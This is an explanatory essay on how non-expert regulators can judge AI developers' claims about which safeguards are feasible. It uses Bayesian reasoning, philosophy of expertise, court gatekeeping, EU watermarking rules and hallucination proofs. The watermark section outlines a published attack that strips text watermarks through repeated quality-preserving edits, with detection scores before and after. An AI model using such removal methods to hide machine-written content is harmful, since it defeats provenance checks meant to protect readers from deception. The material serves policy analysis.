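# How non-expert regulators can weigh AI researchers' claims about which safety measures are feasible

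## Judging experts without being able to check their work

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) depend on technical advice about what developers can do. A rule might require companies to mark machine-written text so that others can detect it, to remove knowledge useful for making weapons from a model, or to stop thieves from copying the model itself. Officials considering such a rule first want to know whether anyone could comply with it. The answer they get is a feasibility claim, a statement that developers can or cannot build a safeguard to a stated standard, at a stated cost and by a stated date. Few officials can check such a claim, because most have never trained a large model and could not rerun the experiments, and the relevant results are often internal to the company that the rule would bind.

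Several groups make these claims, and any of them may be right. Many of the claims come from company researchers, who know their own systems best but whose employers would pay for compliance. Academics answer consultations and testify to committees, and companies sometimes fund their work or supply computing power for it. Trade bodies speak for many firms, and investors warn of costs and lost growth. Campaigners often argue that a safeguard is ready and that companies refuse to use it, though some who want a ban argue that no safeguard will work.

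### Two errors

If an official believes a false claim about whether a safety measure is feasible, the public may lose a safeguard it could have had or rely on one that fails.

Regulators are more likely to notice when they wrongly believe a safeguard will work than when they wrongly believe one is infeasible. A failed safeguard may lead to an accident and an inquiry. But when officials drop a rule because experts called it impossible, they also remove the pressure to attempt it, so a false claim may never be tested. A regulator who learned only from visible failures would grow steadily more skeptical of claims that something can be done, but not of claims that it can't. Delaying the decision doesn't solve this problem, because until a rule is written, the effect is the same as if officials had rejected it as infeasible.

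### Bayes' rule in odds form

Testimony seldom settles such a question, but it should move an official's opinion by some amount. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 25% becomes odds of 1 to 3:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 25% chance that a safeguard is infeasible, and a researcher then testifies that nobody can build it. The official thinks there is an 80% chance the researcher would say this if the safeguard were infeasible, and a 20% chance if it were feasible. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 3 by this ratio gives odds of 4 to 3, so the probability of infeasibility rises from 25% to about 57%.

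Now suppose the researcher would have given the same testimony with probability 60% even if the safeguard were feasible. The ratio falls to 80/60, and the probability rises only to about 31%. If the researcher would say "infeasible" just as often either way, the ratio is 1, and the testimony should not change the official's estimate, however eminent or confident the researcher is. The hard part is estimating the two percentages for a stranger who works in a field the official does not understand.

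### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a layman could tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its modern form in *Experts* (2001), where a novice must decide which of two supposed experts to trust when they contradict each other, without becoming an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had called such trust necessarily blind. Goldman thought that too bleak, and compared the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was at the scene and had good eyesight. He listed five similar checks on intellectual experts: the arguments they offer, agreement by other experts, appraisals of them by other experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

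It is natural to start with the experts' arguments, but they are among the least dependable guides to who is right. Many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot establish whether they are true. The novice also struggles to judge how strongly those premises support the conclusion, but can still watch how the experts debate. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the novice has some reason to infer that the first knows more. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and warns that polish can create a false appearance of it.

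Later writers are more critical of judging experts by their performance in debate. Grundmann, in *Experts*, notes that a quack may debate as well as a competent expert, or better. Counting only good objections and correct answers would require expertise that the novice lacks. Levett and Kovera, in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors evaluate testimony. They gave jurors a written trial transcript and varied both the quality of the defence expert's methods and the prosecution's reply: no expert, a standard opposing expert, or one who addressed the defence expert's methodology. An opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all expert testimony but no better at noticing flaws. A regulator who stages a debate between a company and its critics risks becoming more sceptical of both sides without getting better at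 spotting flawed claims.

Agreement among other experts seems to be stronger evidence, and laypeople can often find out which view most experts in a field hold. How much this agreement counts depends on whether those experts reached their views independently, which is itself disputed.

Appraisals include degrees, posts, prizes and professional accreditation. A layperson can look these up in minutes, and they screen out people with no training. They help much less when both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, used his standing to support the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Credentials also show only past competence. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

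An expert's interests are easier to discover than most other facts about them. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The gap does not show that any particular company-funded report was wrong or insincere, since a stake can also bias an honest judgement. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for outsiders to see. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for funds may habitually overstate how much their evidence proves, especially to people outside the field. Regulators still have to decide how far to discount an expert who has a stake, which is difficult because the best-informed people often have one.

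Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, because claims that only specialists can assess today may later become easy for anyone to check. In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have knowledge that the rest of us lack. Luck is a poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when engineers choose one sequence of steps for landing a craft on the moon. Once novices have verified a few experts in this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or vouch for.

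Goldman ended with a verdict of "neither elation nor gloom".

### The trouble with track records

Track records are scarce. Goldman concedes that a juror cannot collect them in the middle of a trial, and Grundmann adds that experts in many disciplines make few predictions a layperson could check. Even a good record may show a different skill from the one in question. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work, you know the mechanic can fit brake pads, but you have learned little about whether you needed them. Similarly, an engineer who has built ten successful AI products has shown skill at building products. Forecasting that nobody can build a given safeguard takes a different kind of judgement, and the forecast may go untested for the reason given earlier.

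In *Track Records*, Huang asked what would happen if all these obstacles vanished. In a computer simulation, scientists estimate the bias of a coin. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and uses the result to update their estimate, some more accurately than others. Each also has a fixed tendency to listen to colleagues, and averages the opinions of those with the best forecasting scores so far. Every score is public and correct. Huang measured how accurate the group's beliefs were and whether the most trusted scientists were also the most accurate.

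Over 600 runs of 100 rounds, both measures came out worse than in a comparison group whose members ranked one another but never adopted one another's opinions. Early on, some scientists score well by luck, and their errors spread as others copy them. Opinions then become so similar that further tosses barely show who the better judges are. For example, even a long run of results hardly distinguishes a scientist who puts the chance of heads at 0.70 from one who puts it at 0.72. Making half the scientists choose their informants at random helped a little, but having scientists wait 50 rounds before listening to anyone helped much more.

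The coin is very different from a research field, and Huang notes that a similar model, in which people slowly learn whom to consult, gives a much better result. Picking the best expert also matters less in the simulation when all the experts believe nearly the same thing. Still, the simulation weakens the case for the common shortcut of trusting whichever scientists other scientists most admire. In a young field where few predictions have been settled, scientists may be admired because of one early success.

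### Levy's case for giving up

Levy would abandon the problem altogether. He accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people already use them, but he argues that using them to settle a live dispute takes the expertise a novice lacks. Both sides of a lasting controversy have fluent speakers and people with good degrees, and each accuses the other of groupthink and of being swayed by money. To judge whose accusations are fair, a novice would need to know how scientists in that field normally rely on one another and how funding affects the field's results.

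Levy supports the point by comparison with "epistemic trespassing", the philosophers' term for an expert in one field passing judgement on a question in another. Philosophers treat such judgements as unreliable. If a trained virologist is unreliable on the economics of lockdowns, a novice is even less qualified to rule between two economists. Levy says that people who apply the criteria are really extending trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities trusts the people those universities appoint. Someone who trusts the universities' opponents trusts a different set of people in the same way, and is no more careless. His remedy is to change people's surroundings so that the visible signs of trustworthiness match real reliability, much as trade associations and stock exchanges once did for merchants who no longer knew their customers.

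This argument is persuasive about a citizen searching online, but it fits a regulator less well, because officials can hire specialists, demand documents, pay for tests and set the procedure for expert advice. Levy allows, in a footnote, that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one. He also argues that the disputes that persist are the hard ones, because people have usually already used any easy check that exists. But feasibility claims often reach an official before anyone has tried the easy checks.

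*How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Time, 2025) retells a case in which those checks could have helped. In 1999, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, decided to withhold the drug AZT from pregnant women with HIV. He pointed to a large scientific literature on the drug's dangers, and such papers did exist. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that a search of a medical database would have shown that most of them were out of date and new ones were very rare, and that one of the leading critics also held that nobody had proved HIV to exist. Someone without a medical degree could have found this out. Levy could answer that a president who distrusted mainstream medicine would have distrusted the database as well. That may be true of Mbeki, but plenty of officials would be willing to look.

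Levy shows that novices will often misjudge the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, but not that the ratio is always 1, which would mean the evidence was uninformative. If an official interprets a weak sign roughly correctly, it still justifies a small change of opinion, and Levy's argument counts mainly against large changes.

### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson takes the optimistic side of this debate in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge scientific testimony well enough for democratic purposes by asking about four things.

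- **Expertise.** Anderson ranks speakers from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers in the field and finally its leaders. The weight of their word rises steeply over the top few ranks.
- **Honesty.** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.
- **Epistemic responsibility.** Responsible experts answer to other researchers. Those who refuse to share data without good reason, avoid peer review or go to the press before their peers fail this test. So do those who keep repeating a claim after a public refutation without replying to it.
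- **Consensus.** Reviews of the literature, surveys of experts and reports by scientific academies show whether the trustworthy agree. Until they do, laypeople should suspend judgement.

The test for repetition is the most original of these, because a layperson can apply it without following the science. A critic might say that no fossils link one species to another, and a palaeontologist might respond by listing a series leading to modern whales. If the critic then merely repeats the claim, anybody can see that the critic has not answered. An official can check a company's submissions for the same kind of repetition over several rounds of consultation.

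Anderson applied the criteria to climate change, using little more than Wikipedia and its links. She quickly found a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on the subject agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. The opposing side had a petition with 31,072 signatures, 1,400 of them from people claiming a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed such doctorates, it found one active researcher.

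Climate change is a favourable case for Anderson's approach because it has thousands of scientists, decades of publications and a settled majority, while many AI safeguards have none of these. Her ranking also relies on published work, so a company engineer who has built the system in question but published nothing would come near the bottom. Her advice to suspend judgement is harder still for a regulator to follow, because the regulator has to decide whether to write the rule even if experts have not reached a consensus.

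She also reports evidence that people apply the criteria in ways that fit their politics. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When the author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, against 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors, with the same credentials, called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second accepted them. Officials have political values too, so the effect probably applies to them as well.

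### Judges as a test case

American trial judges have faced a version of the regulator's task for decades. Most have no scientific training, yet they decide which expert testimony a jury may hear. From 1923, the governing test was whether the expert's method was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court replaced this test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Blackmun, 1993). Judges now consider five main factors: whether the theory or method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

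Peer review and general acceptance make the judge rely on what other experts think, as Goldman's scheme often does. Error rates, by contrast, serve as a track record for a method rather than a person, and they supply the percentages that Bayes' rule requires. Koehler (2019) calls the guidance sensible but vague, because a judge still has to decide whether an error rate is comfortably low or a laboratory's controls are good enough.

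*Up to the Courts*, an article on forensic testimony, opens with a judge's memory of asking a witness about the error rate. The witness replied that it was zero, because the defendant had been convicted in every case where the witness had testified. The testimony had presumably helped bring about those convictions, so they could hardly confirm it. That judge saw the problem, but many others might not. For *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Gatowski and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of state judges and found overwhelming support for the role of gatekeeper. But only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea behind the question about testing, and only 4% clearly understood error rate.

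Experiments also suggest that judges struggle to assess the quality of an expert's research. For *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), Kovera and McAuliff gave judges descriptions of an expert's research, varying its soundness and whether it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Seventeen per cent said they would admit the evidence, regardless of its internal validity, and publication made no difference to their decisions. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera explains that the worry behind the follow-up work was that if judges admitted weak science, lawyers and jurors would have to catch it. A 2019 article by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, found that judges, attorneys and mock jurors were all largely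 insensitive to the quality of the science behind psychological testimony. Judges can ask questions in a real hearing, which a written description doesn't allow, so these results may understate how well they do in court.

Training appears to help. In the 2000 experiment, judges with scientific training rated the valid study higher than untrained judges did, and rated a study with a confound (a second factor that could explain its result) lower. A survey summarised by CSAFE (2025), an American centre for forensic statistics, found that judges underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, though much less than lawyers, laypeople and even some forensic practitioners do. Judges who reported more training also reported excluding more evidence. The survey cannot show that training caused this difference, because people who already distrust weak evidence may be more likely to take courses.

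The alternative is to give generalists help with the appraisal. Koehler wants judges to look to the broader scientific community for guidance, and *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* (2025) explores a formal peer review procedure that would give courts independent assessments of expert reports. A regulator could commission such reviews more easily than a judge can, because it has more time and no trial under way. It would still have to choose the reviewers, and Levy's objection applies equally to that choice.

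## What a feasibility claim asserts and what would refute it

Before regulators can estimate how readily an expert would call a safeguard infeasible, they need to know what the expert means by "infeasible." An expert who says "it can't be done" may mean that a mathematical proof rules the safeguard out, that nobody has found a method, that the known method costs too much, or that engineers won't finish before the rule takes effect. Similarly, an expert who says "it can be done" may be referring to one laboratory result, a product that millions of people use, or a system that skilled attackers have failed to break.

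| Claim | Evidence for it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Proved impossible | A proof that independent mathematicians have checked | An error in the proof, or a mismatch between what it rules out and what the rule requires |
| No known method | Serious attempts that failed | One working method |
| Too costly, slow or damaging to performance | Measured costs and losses | A cheaper or better version, or a benefit that outweighs the cost |
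| Not possible by the deadline | Missing parts, and the time that similar projects took | Delivery on time |
| Shown once | A test that outsiders can repeat | Failure to repeat it |
| Shown at scale | Results from ordinary use by many people | Errors or costs that grow too large in use |
| Shown to hold against opponents | Failed attacks by capable people who wanted to succeed | One successful attack |

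### What "it can't be done" may mean

An impossibility result is a proof that nothing can meet a precisely stated requirement under precisely stated assumptions. No later invention can overturn a correct proof, which gives speakers a reason to present weaker claims as impossibility results. Officials can rarely check the mathematics, but they can often check whether the proof and the rule state the same requirement.

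"No known method" describes the present state of knowledge, and it can go out of date in a month. One example is forensic detection, which recognises AI-generated content that carries no mark. In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written to help companies comply with EU law, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) judged it too immature to meet the law's requirements. They made it optional and let companies that use it restrict access to the results until something better emerges.

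A claim that a safeguard slows a model or lowers its scores too much combines a measurement with a value judgement. Engineers can measure the slowdown or the drop in scores, but whether it is too much depends on the harm the safeguard prevents, and engineers have no special authority on that. Sometimes the measurement is also wrong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that experts were rejecting claims that watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks, make AI writing worse. There are mathematical grounds for doubting such claims. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes two text watermarks that do not lower quality on average. Across all the secret keys a company might pick, marked text follows the same probability distribution as unmarked text, or one that no practical computation can distinguish from it.

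Someone who says a safety measure is impossible by the deadline concedes that it is possible later. Companies partly control whether this claim comes true, because they won't finish in time if they don't start the work. The claim may justify extending the deadline, but not dropping the requirement.

An official can find out what an expert means by "infeasible" by asking whether the measure would become feasible with ten times the money or three more years. If the expert says yes, the claim is about cost or time.

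### What "it can be done" may mean

One working example is enough to show that someone can build a safeguard, as long as the example meets the stated standard and outsiders can repeat the test. Nobody has to explain why earlier attempts failed. But the example may be poor evidence of how the safeguard will perform in other languages, on other kinds of content or at a thousand times the volume. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would make about one false accusation in a trial of 100 human-written essays, and about 100,000 across ten million.

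*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that policymakers ask what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, of which experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer such questions, but not the broader claim, made by some developers, that it can reason like a graduate scientist. The brief concentrates on what models can do, but the method also applies to safeguards. If a company tests a detector only on unedited English essays, for example, the results don't support the claim that it "detects AI text", because that claim also covers translated, edited and very short text.

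Security is harder to show. A safeguard is secure only if no opponent will find a way through it, even with methods that nobody has thought of yet. Testers can't prove this; at most they can report that their own attacks failed. "This safeguard is secure" has the same logical form as "nobody can build this safeguard", because both claims deny that something exists and a single example would refute either one. Anyone who accepts ten failed attacks as proof that a safeguard is secure should, by the same reasoning, accept ten failed attempts to build a safeguard as proof that it can't be built.

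Designers can often repair a safeguard after someone breaks it, and attackers then look for another weakness. A claim of security therefore means little without a date and details of who tested the safeguard, how much access they had and how long they spent.

### What failed attempts show

Failed attempts are the usual evidence that no method exists. How much they prove depends on how likely each attempt was to succeed if the safeguard is in fact feasible. Suppose an official starts at even odds, and a feasible safeguard would yield to each serious, independent attempt with probability 0.2. If the safeguard is feasible, an attempt fails with probability 0.8. If it is infeasible, every attempt fails. After *n* failures, Bayes' rule gives

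odds that the safeguard is feasible = 1 × 0.8ⁿ

Five failures lower the odds to about 0.33 to 1, a probability of about 25%, and fifteen lower them to about 0.035 to 1, or about 3%.

This result depends heavily on the figure of 0.2. If the problem is harder and each attempt has only a 0.05 chance of success, the probability that the measure is feasible is still 44% after five failures and 32% after fifteen. An official who thinks 0.2 and 0.05 are equally likely should put it at about 20% after fifteen failures. The researchers making the claim are often the people best placed to judge how hard the problem is.

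Fifteen teams that used the same method may also count as little more than one attempt, which on the original figures would leave the probability at 44%. Attempts also count for less if they were half-hearted or used tools from several years ago. If nobody has tried, "there is no known method" is true whether or not the safeguard is feasible, so it is no evidence either way. An official who hears that "everyone has failed" should therefore ask for a list of the attempts, with the method, the budget and what went wrong in each. The list will probably be incomplete, because researchers often leave failures unpublished and companies may keep successes to themselves.

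The same arithmetic applies to security tests. An official might think a safeguard is as likely as not to have a serious flaw, and that each tester would have a 20% chance of finding it. If fifteen testers then fail to find one, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 3%. But a tester with a fixed fee and two weeks may miss a flaw that a determined attacker would find in a year. And a 3% chance might be acceptable for a mark on advertising images but not for the safeguards on a model that could help someone build a weapon.

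### From a proof about watermarks to "the rule is infeasible"

Watermarking of AI-generated content shows how a valid proof can lead to an unjustified conclusion about a rule. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In one common watermark design, the system selects a set of favoured tokens at each step and makes the model slightly more likely to choose them. A detector that knows which tokens were favoured can then calculate whether the text contains more of them than chance would produce.

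Suppose half of all tokens are favoured at each step, and that the watermark raises their share in the finished text to 60%. In ordinary text of *n* tokens, the number of favoured ones averages *n*/2, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. The detector's score is the distance from that average in standard deviations:

z = (favoured tokens − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2)

A marked text of 25 tokens scores 1, which unmarked text often reaches by chance. At 200 tokens the score is about 2.8, which unmarked text reaches about 3 times in 1,000. At 1,000 tokens it is about 6.3, which unmarked text almost never reaches. Short texts are therefore hard to watermark, however good the engineering. If a question has only one correct answer in one correct format, the model has no choices it can use to carry a mark, so nobody can watermark the reply.

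Zhang and colleagues distinguish weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark survives a specified set of changes, which must at least include copying and pasting the marked text. A strong watermark would survive every change that an attacker with limited computing power could make without noticeably spoiling the content. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can meet two conditions. The attacker must be able to tell whether an altered version is as good as the original. They must also be able to make small random changes that preserve quality often enough and that, over many steps, can lead to a wide range of other good outputs.

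Their proof relies on the observation that a cheating student only needs an essay that would get the same grade as the marked one, even if its meaning is different. Marked texts can be only a small share of all the good essays on a topic, because otherwise the detector would flag essays that people wrote themselves. An attacker who keeps making changes that don't lower the grade will therefore almost certainly end up with an unmarked essay. This works even if the attacker doesn't know the secret key or which watermark the company uses.

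From here, an opponent of mandatory marking might argue as follows:

1. No watermark can withstand an attacker who has the two abilities.
2. Real attackers have them.
3. The law requires a mark that such attackers can't remove without spoiling the content.
4. The law makes no allowance for what is technically possible.
5. Companies have no way to comply except by watermarking.
6. Therefore no company can comply.

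The theorem supplies the opening premise, and Zhang and colleagues give good evidence that real attackers have the two abilities. They tried a general attack on three published text watermarks, and the average detection scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7. All three final scores are below 1.645, the level at which a detector would wrongly flag 5% of ordinary text. Another AI model compared the altered texts with the originals and rated them between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. That rating covered only texts on which the attack had succeeded, so it may make the attack look better than it is. The attack also removed watermarks from images. Zhang and colleagues expected both abilities to become easier to acquire as models improved, and models have improved a great deal since 2023.

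The argument fails when applied to the law. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read and to make the output detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable (able to work with other companies' systems), robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the article define robustness to include accurate detection under deliberate attack and after ordinary editing. So a mark that survives only copying and pasting doesn't satisfy the law. But the law requires marks to resist attacks only as far as available technology allows, whereas the theorem concerns a mark that defeats every attacker with the two abilities.

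Under the Commission's definition of "technically feasible", companies need not use a method that nobody has yet developed or put on the market. But feasibility is objective and does not depend on a particular company's resources, so a company can't excuse itself by saying that its own engineers don't know how. A company can be excused from a degree of robustness if no available method achieves it, even without a proof that it is impossible. The theorem adds only a reason to think that, for the strongest kind of mark, this excuse will be permanent.

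The premise that companies have no alternative to watermarks is partly true. Image, audio and video files can carry metadata (information attached to the file). A company can also keep records of its output and compare suspect content against them. But plain text can't carry metadata, and records alone are not enough under the code of practice.

If a law did require marks that nobody could remove, the argument would be sound, or close to it. The theorem also counts against campaigners' promises that watermarks will stop determined deceivers. Opponents of the rule can fairly ask what it is worth if the people most likely to deceive can strip the mark. Zhang and colleagues, who proved the theorem, still see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI output out of training data, tracing exact copies, and making cheating and misinformation harder. Whether those benefits justify the rule is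 a separate question from whether it is feasible.

### How the EU settled the question

The EU left the technical detail to a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026. According to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, and more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part. *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morais Leitão, reports that the Commission found the code adequate on 8 July and that the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply, but signing is not conclusive proof.

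Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that no single technique could yet meet all four of the law's requirements for most content shared online. Signatories must therefore apply two layers of marking to images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. One layer is metadata with a digital signature that exposes tampering, and the other is an imperceptible watermark embedded in the content so that it is hard to separate. A company may later use a single technique if it can prove to the authorities that it works at least as well.

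The exceptions follow the different meanings of "it can't be done" fairly closely. Plain text needs only the watermark because it can't carry metadata. Very short text needs no watermark, but text of more than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) does, even though detection is less reliable at around that length than in long documents. To limit the damage from misleading results, companies may for now restrict text detectors to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. AI built into a closed physical product, such as a car's navigation system, also needs only a single layer if its output can't leave the product.

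The Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 also exempt companies from marking fleeting content, such as scenes that a video game generates during play, if marking is not technically feasible and the players know that AI is producing the content. Strictly technical output that stays inside a business is exempt because marking it would cost too much for the little it would achieve. Source code is exempt because it is meant for computers to run and the law aims to protect people from deception, which is a reason unrelated to feasibility.

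In June 2026 no common standard existed for making different companies' watermark detectors work together, so the drafters gave signatories until 2 February 2027 to adopt one of several solutions. The second draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that this became one option among several in the final code. Keeping records of output, which the first draft would have required "where necessary", became optional. The drafters made these changes after receiving written comments, but an outsider can't tell from the final text whether feasibility, cost or privacy persuaded them.

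Robustness remains the least settled part of the code. Signatories must show that their marks survive ordinary operations such as compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and translation, and must assess how well they resist plausible attacks. But the drafters again added the qualifier "to the extent technically feasible", and they asked for "low error rates" without giving a number. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their systems against internal ones, subject to review by the authorities. A regulator challenging a company's account of what is feasible will therefore start with the company's own measurements. The code also doesn't settle who is liable when someone spreads a deepfake after stripping its robust mark, a question that Slaughter and May (2026), another law firm, raised when the code was published.

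Article 50(2) has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, as planned, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the deadline for systems already on the market to 2 December 2026. That extension ended on schedule, as Jarovsky (2026) reported that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Companies that fail to mark their output now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

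According to a list kept by the European Commission (2026), 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signing does not prove that two-layer marking works, but companies that have promised to do it can no longer easily claim that it is impossible. Outsiders can now begin to measure whether the marks hold up on billions of real outputs and against deliberate attempts to remove them.

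### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Suppose a regulator proposed a limit on false statements by chatbots that answer medical questions. A company might reply that mathematicians have proved hallucination inevitable. It could cite *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which proves a theorem to that effect.

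"Hallucination is Inevitable" defines hallucination in a simplified formal world, where a model hallucinates if its output differs from that of a "ground truth function" that gives the correct answer to every question. It uses results from learning theory to show that no language model can learn every function a computer could calculate, so any model used as a general problem solver will get some answers wrong. The paper argues that this must also be true in the real world, because the real world contains the formal one and is more complicated.

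Results of this kind commonly rest on a diagonal argument. The argument starts with a list of models and a numbered list of questions. It then defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on down the list. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The argument is valid, but it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong on the questions that people ask. Even infinitely many errors can be rare. For example, there are infinitely many square numbers, yet they make up only 0.1% of the first million whole numbers, and their share keeps shrinking as the range grows.

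Suzuki, He and colleagues accept the theorem in their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), but deny that it explains the trouble people have with actual models. A rule that allowed one false statement in 10,000 answers would be consistent with the theorem. The proof doesn't settle whether anyone could meet that standard, which depends on known methods and their costs.

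The theorem also applies to models that must handle every kind of problem. A chatbot that answers questions about the approved doses of 500 drugs has a finite task, and a lookup table could get every answer right. The more narrowly a regulator defines the use, the less relevant an impossibility result about general problem solvers is.

A model can also decline to answer. Read literally, Xu and colleagues' definition of hallucination includes "I don't know" whenever a correct answer exists, because the output differs from the truth. A patient or a regulator would not call that a hallucination. A developer can build a chatbot that never states a falsehood by making it decline every question, but it would be useless. It is harder to build one that is both accurate and useful.

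Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, concludes from the theorem that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination instead of eliminating it, using external sources of information and human checks. This advice is sensible, but a company could use it to excuse any error rate. A regulator can prevent this by setting two limits, such as at most one false statement per 1,000 answers and a refusal rate of no more than 10% on a specified set of questions. Both are needed because a company could meet the first by having its model refuse too often, or the second by having it guess. If the company then claims that meeting both limits is impossible, a test could refute that claim.

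## Discounting a claim for its speaker's incentives

A company that says it cannot meet a limit on false statements will save money if the regulator believes it. The company therefore has a conflict of interest, a stake that gives a speaker a reason to make a claim whether or not it is true. The term does not imply that the speaker is dishonest, and many people with a conflict still report exactly what they found.

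A personal stake can bias a speaker unconsciously or lead them to misstate the facts deliberately. An engineer whose bonus depends on a launch date may search harder for a safeguard's flaws than for ways to fix them, and sincerely conclude that it will never work. Or the engineer may know that the safeguard works and deny it.

Officials can rarely tell whether a speaker is lying or sincerely pessimistic, but they don't need to know this to set the discount. Under Bayes' rule, the discount depends only on how often the speaker would say "infeasible" if the safeguard were infeasible, and how often if it were feasible. A liar and a sincere pessimist who would say it equally often in each case deserve the same discount. The difference matters more when officials choose a remedy. Penalties for false statements may deter the liar but do nothing about an engineer who believes the claim, whereas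 an independent test can expose a false claim from either.

### The discount in numbers

Suppose an official starts at even odds on whether a safeguard is feasible and then hears one of three pieces of testimony. The percentages are invented for illustration.

| Testimony | Chance of hearing it if it is true | Chance of hearing it if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim afterwards |
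|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that would pay for the safeguard says "infeasible" | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| A disinterested expert says "infeasible" | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| The same firm says "feasible" | 20% | 5% | 4 | 80% |

The official learns very little when the firm calls a safeguard infeasible, because the firm would probably say so even if it were feasible. The same claim from the expert is much stronger evidence, because the expert would seldom make it about a feasible safeguard.

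When the firm calls a safeguard feasible, it makes a statement against interest, which is a claim that harms its speaker's interests if believed. If the firm calls feasible safeguards infeasible 80% of the time, it correctly calls them feasible the other 20%. Such admissions are rare, but they are almost as informative as the expert's testimony.

The discount depends heavily on the 80% chance that the firm would call a feasible safeguard infeasible. If that chance were only 50%, the firm's testimony would raise the official's belief that the safeguard is infeasible to about 66%. An official can roughly estimate this figure from the firm's responses to earlier rules, including any that it called impossible and later met. The official can also compare what the firm tells regulators with what it tells customers, who may want to hear that the same safeguard already works.

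When firms have the same incentives, testimony from many of them may be little stronger as evidence than testimony from one. If ten firms each gave testimony with a ratio of 1.19, and their answers were independent, the official's belief would rise to about 85%. But ten firms that face the same costs, and perhaps share a trade body, would be likely to say the same thing whether or not it was true.

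An official can also discount too much. An official who concludes that a safeguard must be feasible because a company says it isn't would have to think the company says this more often about feasible safeguards than about infeasible ones.

### How sponsors affect research

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on how a stake affects what experts report, because companies and public bodies fund many comparable studies. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) gathered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without company sponsorship. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At the first ratio, if 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies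 would.

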